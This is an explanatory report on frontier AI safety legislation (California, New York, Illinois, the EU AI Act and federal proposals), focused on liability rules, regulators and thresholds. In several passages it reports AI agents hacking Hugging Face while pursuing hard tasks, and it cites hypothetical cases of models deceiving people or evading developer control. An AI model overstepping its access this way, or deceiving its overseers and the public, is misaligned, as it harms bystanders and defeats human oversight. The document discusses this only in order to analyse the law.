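# Liability, regulators and small-developer exemptions in frontier AI safety bills

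## What frontier AI bills are and the main ones since 2024

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places safety duties on companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers call these frontier models. The duties concern a few very large harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over a model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a comparable chapter. The United States has no federal equivalent as of December 2026, though members of Congress have made three serious proposals.

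Much other AI legislation regulates how AI is used. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts frontier bills with Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024. That law placed duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. Under such a law, a bank that scores loan applicants with a model has duties, while a novelist who checks spelling with the same model has none. A frontier bill covers neither of them, because it puts duties on the model's developer before anyone knows how customers will use the model. The EU AI Act covers both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, with separate rules for each.

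### The duties most of the laws share

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine documents up to June 2026. Six are state bills, and the others are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model law that the developer Anthropic proposed. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, take measures to reduce the risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. Most also include incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

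CSIS attributes the agreement among the nine documents to the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups repeatedly taking part in the drafting, so it is less independent than it might appear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, backed California's first bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The shared duties are also close to what the leading developers already did voluntarily, so their wide adoption is weak evidence that they are enough.

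The newest state law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), for example, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one. It must also cover decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and the use of outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

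The state sets the topics a framework must cover, and the company decides what to write about each, including the thresholds. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. One weakness of this approach is that a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, though the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework section and does not certify that a model is safe.

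Incident reporting gives officials information that the published documents may lack. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York sets the same deadlines, according to CSIS. California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The EU code has more deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

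The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links a burst of federal bills to that episode. Under the Illinois text, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breakout that injured no one would still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal FRONTIER Act is broader on this point. Its official July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists loss of control without requiring injury.

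Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company knows something and does not report it. SB 315 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities about a substantial danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who raised the concern monthly updates. New York is the exception among the three states. CSIS notes that New York legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before the final text, and calls this a missed opportunity.

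### FLOP and catastrophic risk

Most frontier AI bills identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. They measure it in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. This is a total, whereas "FLOPS" in hardware descriptions usually means operations per second. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each sustained 10^15 operations per second.

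A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion word fragments takes about 10^26 operations. In Illinois the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

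The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The EU set its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate models below that. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. These counts are incomplete because developers often keep their training figures private. Most of the US laws also set a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, typically $500 million a year.

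The second definition on which these laws rest is that of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
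- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

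The definition is narrow because a harm must meet every part of it. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people over a year would not qualify, because there would be no single incident and bad advice is not on the list. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were already real. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes him citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility. But a human gunman encouraged by a chatbot fits none of the listed routes, however many people he shot. These laws do not cover most of the harm that AI does today, and lawmakers meant them for rarer and larger events.

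Small changes of wording affect which harms count. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required 100 deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft of June 2026 left out the words "single incident", which would let many smaller harms together meet the threshold. The EU has the broadest definition, under which a serious incident includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment.

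### Legal terms

Arguments about who should pay for harm use three terms from injury law. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper is liable if a customer slips on a spill left on the floor all afternoon, but probably not if the shopkeeper mopped it up within a minute. *Strict liability* applies even when the person or company that caused the harm took care. A demolition firm that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charges. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product, such as a toaster whose wiring starts a kitchen fire. It overlaps with the other two because American courts apply strict liability to some defects and a standard close to reasonable care to others.

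Unlike damages, which go to the victim, a *civil penalty* goes to the government, and usually nobody needs to have been hurt. For example, a city can fine a restaurant for a filthy kitchen even if no diner gets sick. In Illinois, the penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

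A *private right of action* lets people sue under a statute themselves. Federal telemarketing law contains one, so a person who receives illegal robocalls can sue the caller for $500 a call. SB 315 creates no such right but leaves existing remedies in place. A victim could still sue for negligence, but not merely because a company had broken the Act.

Legislatures often leave the details of a law to an agency, which writes them through *rulemaking*. For example, Congress requires nutrition labels on packaged food, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what goes on them after publishing a draft and taking comments. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, three sets of rules would have 180-day deadlines, including one on the minimum contents of safety frameworks.

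*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. For example, the federal government sets the safety standards for airliners, so Ohio cannot require a different cockpit. A federal floor is milder because states may exceed it. Employers covered by the federal minimum wage law must pay at least $7.25 an hour, and any state may require more. The FRONTIER Act has moved from overriding state laws towards setting a floor. As introduced, it barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

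### The main measures and their status

The first of these bills was California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, and required the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous.

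Newsom then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasized transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took the same approach and became law three months later. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill but ended up close to SB 53 after negotiation with the governor, and Illinois built on both. None of these later laws contains the shutdown requirement.

| Measure | Sponsor | Status on 5 December 2026 | Description |
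|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Gov. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety and shutdown duties for developers, with duties for computing-cluster operators and auditors |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Risk assessment, incident reports and security for the largest models, alongside rules on high-risk uses |
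| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Gov. Newsom signed it in September 2025; in effect since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | Gov. Hochul signed it in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Sen. Bill Cunningham | Not law | Conditional immunity from lawsuits over the gravest harms for developers that publish safety reports |
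| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Rep. Daniel Didech | Gov. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | In House committee since 23 July 2026; Trahan is revising it | Frameworks, incident reports and review by licensed private verifiers |
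| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Discussion draft; outline published on 19 November 2026 | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Made public by early December 2026; not law | Licensing: government approval before the release of an advanced model |

Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, dates the start of California's law to January 2026 and New York's to January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect in stages, and the summaries conflict. National Law Review puts incident reporting and whistleblower protection in 2028, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the whistleblower duties to 2027, when the Act takes effect. The enrolled text supports 2027 for both, because it sets a 2028 start only for the framework and the audit. From January 2027,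 large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

The federal proposals are at an earlier stage and still changing. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision.

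The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with backing from both parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Maloy, of Utah, is its only Republican backer. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three but say its biggest problem is delay, since most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

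Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed with him in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. For now, the binding American rules are state laws.

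The measures in the table differ most over three questions, and a bill answers each of them even where its text is silent:

1. Who pays when a frontier model causes harm? If a bill has no liability clause, courts apply the negligence and product law that already exists.
2. Which public body, if any, oversees the developers? If a bill creates no regulator, the work falls to existing officials, typically the attorney general.
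3. Which developers are too small to be covered? If a bill has no revenue test, a start-up that trains a model above the computing line carries the same duties as Google.

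## The case for making developers pay for harm their models cause

A company that releases a frontier model collects the revenue, while much of the risk falls on people who never bought the model. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. A factory that empties waste into a river, for example, saves money on disposal while the towns downstream pay for clean water. Customers can ask for a lower price or a better contract when a product is risky, but a hospital whose computers go down because somebody else's AI agent broke in never had the chance to bargain. Liability moves the cost back to the company that decides how long to test a model and when to release it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that this gives the company a financial reason to look for risks before release.

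The developer also knows the most about its model. It has the training data, the test results and the records of what its engineers considered and rejected, while outsiders mostly see what it chooses to publish. An official who writes a list of required precautions has to know which ones work. The official needs to know much less if the law makes the developer pay for the harm and lets its engineers choose the precautions. Victims who sue lack the same information. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, calls proving negligence an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developer's labs.

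### A worked example

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Spending $50 million on a precaution, perhaps some months of extra testing, would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $20 million. The precaution prevents $80 million in expected harm for $50 million, so it is worth taking for society, but whether the developer takes it depends on the liability rule.

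| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million | Takes the precaution |
| Negligence, and the court can tell that the precaution was available | $100 million | $50 million | Takes the precaution |
| Negligence, and the court cannot tell | $0 | $50 million | Skips the precaution |

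Under strict liability, a developer that takes the precaution spends $50 million on it and expects to pay $20 million in damages, for a total of $70 million. Doing nothing would cost $100 million in expected damages, so the developer takes the precaution even if no judge or official knows the precaution exists.

A negligence rule works equally well when a court can tell what the developer should have done. Since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), American judges have often compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Here the precaution would have cost $50 million and prevented $80 million in expected harm, so leaving it out was careless. A developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, even if the accident still happened.

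Sometimes a court cannot tell that the precaution was available, perhaps because only the developer's own staff knew of the method or because it was still a half-finished research idea. Victims then cannot show what the developer should have done differently, and the developer saves $50 million by skipping the precaution. In practice, victims will often have some chance of proving the lapse. If that chance is 30%, the developer expects to pay $30 million in damages, which is still less than the $50 million precaution. It will take the precaution only if the chance is above 50%.

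Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose the release would earn $60 million before the cost of the precaution. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, the developer takes the precaution, releases the model and clears $10 million, while the public bears the remaining $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. That is the right outcome only if the $60 million reflects most of the model's benefit, and users and the public may gain far more than they pay for. The example also assumes that the developer can pay $10 billion and that victims can prove the model caused the harm, and neither is certain.

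### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil sets out the fullest version of this case in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He argues that US law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish and deter.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, assumes that nobody knows how to make frontier systems reliably safe. A company could follow every standard practice and still cause a disaster, and its victims would struggle to prove it negligent for not using a safer method that hadn't been invented. Strict liability would give the company a reason to develop such a method. Weil fears that under a checklist, the company would think mainly about what the attorney general could prove.

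American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is plainly not in common use. Weil argues that a system also meets the risk condition if it could cause more than $500 million in damage and its makers do not know how to make it safe. He admits that courts may be reluctant to class software with explosives. People who think the risk is small when developers take ordinary care will reject the comparison.

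At a minimum, Weil would apply strict liability to harms from unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior. A chatbot's bad tax advice could stay under ordinary law.

Strict liability alone does little about the largest harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that no company could compensate the victims. If a harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer would pay no more for one ten times as large. Weil calls such risks uninsurable because the damages would also exceed the coverage of any plausible insurance policy.

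Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, describes the plan as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. If the system tricks people into joining and thirty of them fall ill, the developer can afford to compensate them. But a system that deceives people to finish its task might do far worse with more power, so under Weil's rule the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

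In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil states the goal as a match between the damages a developer expects to pay and the harm it expects to cause. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

- A release has one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million.
- The developer's assets and insurance come to $100 billion. Its expected payment for the catastrophe is therefore only $1 million, which leaves $99 million of expected harm that it will never pay for.
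- The same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a small accident first. If the court in that case awards $9.9 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected bill rises by the missing $99 million.

The award depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the right award would be $99 billion. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to help choose between the two figures.

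The US Constitution may also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than about nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be lawful. If the small accident did $20 million of damage, Weil's award would be 495 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm.

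Most states also allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that either state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. None of the AI bills described below adopts his formula.

Weil concedes two other limits in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. Some uninsurable risks may produce no small accident before a disaster, which would leave courts no case in which to award the damages. A company that advances the frontier may also lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, and he thinks the law could not sensibly hold it liable for their conduct.

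Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives liability the main role because it deals directly with the externality. They disagree about emphasis, since Weil also called SB 1047's required precautions reasonable. He would add insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, though Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

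### Laws that keep the test of reasonable care

Several of the American proposals date from autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents.

The break-in is a good test of the proposals. OpenAI attributes it to models that turned to hacking to solve hard tasks, so apparently no person intended it. Hugging Face was a bystander. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

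California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes the smallest change. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defense that the AI acted autonomously. It creates no new right to sue, so the underlying claim still determines who can sue, for what type of harm, and under what standard of proof. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still deny that the AI caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, argue that the plaintiff was partly at fault, or show that they took ordinary care.

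Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend a California lawsuit over the break-in by arguing that its agents had acted on their own, but it could still argue that it had been careful. The law would not change the worked example, because a developer that skipped an unknown precaution could make that same argument without blaming the machine.

SB 1047 would have gone further. The final text, which the legislature passed in August 2024 after weakening the liability clause, required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or harm of similar severity.

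Only the state could sue under the bill. The attorney general had to prove a violation, and could seek a civil penalty if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to customers, and courts could look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

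The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If the computing had cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $20 million, even if the harm came to $10 billion. The attorney general could also seek ordinary and punitive damages. Weil criticized an earlier version of this formula because training costs are easy to calculate but may have little to do with risk.

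Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill deals only with hacking and would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Dickinson Wright explains that the existing law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

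According to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, the bill would make a company or person that knowingly runs an agent liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. It would also make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, also reports that civil and criminal liability would extend to both operators and developers. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. The existing Act already lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 bring a private claim.

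Under this rule, a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody meant the agent to break in. The rule fits the Hugging Face incident well, because a company that trains agents on hard computing tasks has reason to know that they can hack. However, reasonable safeguards would remain a defense, so under this rule too, developers would not take precautions that are still unknown.

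Murphy says that executives could face prison. This may be the bill's strongest deterrent, because a prison sentence falls on the person who made the decision, while a fine is just another cost to a large company. But courts would then have to answer the hardest question about the bill, which is whose knowledge counts when an agent does the damage. Criminal law usually depends on a person's state of mind, and "recklessly" normally describes someone who knew of a risk and ignored it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assuming criminal intent in a developer merely because its agent broke the law.

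### Treating a model as a product

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and three texts would settle the question for AI.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, covers almost all AI. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that it includes any software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions. The Act would cover a start-up's scheduling app as well as a frontier model.

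Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the text of the bill, a victim could win in any of four ways:

- The developer designed the system without reasonable care.
- It failed to take reasonable care over warnings or instructions.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the developer.

In each case the victim must show that the failure caused the harm. Only the last ground imposes strict liability, which means the developer pays even if it took "all possible care". Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court.

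The harm does not have to be catastrophic. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. A 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has similar liability rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft covers property damage, physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish.

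A victim who claims that the design was careless must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The victims in the worked example cannot do this. The bill offers three ways around this. A court may waive the requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", or infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The victim may also sue on the strict ground, which does not explicitly require an alternative design, though it is hard to see how a court would call a complex model defective without comparing it with something better.

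Under the AI LEAD Act, meeting a safety regulation would not be enough to avoid liability, but breaking one would make the product defective for the risks the regulation addresses. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. A business that uses a developer's system could be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business could have to pay in its place. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which may raise constitutional objections, according to National Law Review.

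The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, one of two model bills the Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures in 2026, covers only frontier models. It treats the developer as the manufacturer, so injured people would sue under the state's existing product law, with no minimum harm required. Distributors and businesses that deploy the model could also be liable if their own conduct helped cause the harm.

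The victim must still prove a defect. Under the bill, courts would consider whether the developer tested the model properly before release, whether it protected the model from theft and misuse, and whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped the model in time. A shutdown button would not protect the developer from liability if nobody could press it fast enough.

This bill deals more directly with hidden evidence than the AI LEAD Act. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and following industry practice or government rules would not be a sufficient defense by itself. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else altered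 the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration. This defense is hard to prove for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights can usually foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards.

In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume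 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if its own update caused the defect. It can usually avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defense. This defense protects developers in the situation that most concerns Weil, where nobody yet understands how a model can fail.

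Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped in such cases. It would have left the test of fault to national law but let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it in October. Businesses, and people who have lost only money, must therefore rely on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

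Product law centers on sales, so it fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly. The strict liability claim in the AI LEAD Act, for instance, depends on whether the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", but a model that never left the company was never sold or distributed. Hugging Face could still try the Act's claim for careless design.

### Liability to bystanders and for catastrophes

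Two federal proposals focus on bystanders. Rep. Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, published a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it attempts to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and to make it easier for third parties to sue them. Those suits would be for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

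Bystanders need a liability law more than customers do, because a customer can sue for breach of contract, while a bystander has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. American courts also often reject negligence claims from bystanders who have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its payment provider might get no compensation.

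As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft SAFE AI Act, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description closely. Misuse fits less well. If a criminal told a model to attack a bank, a court might find that the clause did not apply, because somebody intended the action.

The effect on incentives depends on what a victim must prove. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only an unintended action and the resulting harm, so the developer in the worked example takes the precaution. If the victim must also prove carelessness, the developer again does not take an unknown precaution.

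The strictest text is the second of the model bills, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Anyone who suffered such harm could sue, alone or in a class action. The victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that the developer was careless. The state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for harm to critical infrastructure.

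The bill counts deaths, injuries and property damage that add up over twelve months, and it does not list the ways the harm must occur. It would therefore cover a chatbot whose dangerous medical advice led to 100 deaths within a year, a case that falls outside the Illinois definition.

Under these thresholds, if a model kills 99 people, their families must prove negligence or a defect under existing law, but if it kills 100, they need to prove only causation. The break-in at Hugging Face would fall well below the thresholds unless it had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

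Another clause in the bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous under the state's common law. The Institute's summary applies this label only when a model causes catastrophic harm, but the clause has no such limit. Victims of a smaller accident could therefore cite it in an ordinary lawsuit and ask for strict liability. A legislature that wanted to spare developers from such claims would need to redraft the clause.

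Every frontier developer that contributed to the model could be liable for the whole harm, and could then recover a share from the others. Businesses that deploy the model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt from the Act, though not from other law. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or against its design. It also could not rely on contracts that force victims into arbitration or make customers cover its losses. Dickinson Wright cites a large AI provider whose new terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

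The rule is slightly different for open-weight models. The developer would be liable for five years after release, including for harm caused by models that other people derive from its own, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. That test reintroduces some of the argument about what the company should have known.

In the worked example, the ARCH Act would lead the developer to take the precaution if the $10 billion harm was property damage. It does less about uninsurable risk, because it has no rule for punitive damages after a near miss. A company whose model might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe could still lose no more than it owns.

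## The case for limiting liability or leaving it to existing law

California, New York and Illinois wrote none of these liability rules into their frontier AI laws. Those laws penalize developers for breaking the duties in the statute and leave lawsuits over harm to ordinary law. Other legislators have proposed conditional immunity, which would protect a developer from lawsuits if it published certain documents or passed a private inspection. Some people want legislatures to pass no liability law and let judges adapt the rules on negligence and defective products, as judges did for cars.

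Immunity is the only option that takes away an injured person's claims. A penalty law leaves existing remedies in place, so the person has much the same claims as they would under no new law.

### Penalties for breaking the statute

The three states' penalty clauses are nearly identical. Each lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. Illinois also penalizes developers that fail to have the yearly audit done. The terms below come from the enrolled Illinois text, the amending bill on the New York State Senate website, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in a database of AI legislation.

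| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue for it | Lawsuits by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general only | Existing remedies remain. The text neither creates nor rules out a private right of action over the safety duties. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | Existing remedies remain. No private right of action |
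| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general only | Existing remedies remain. No private right of action |

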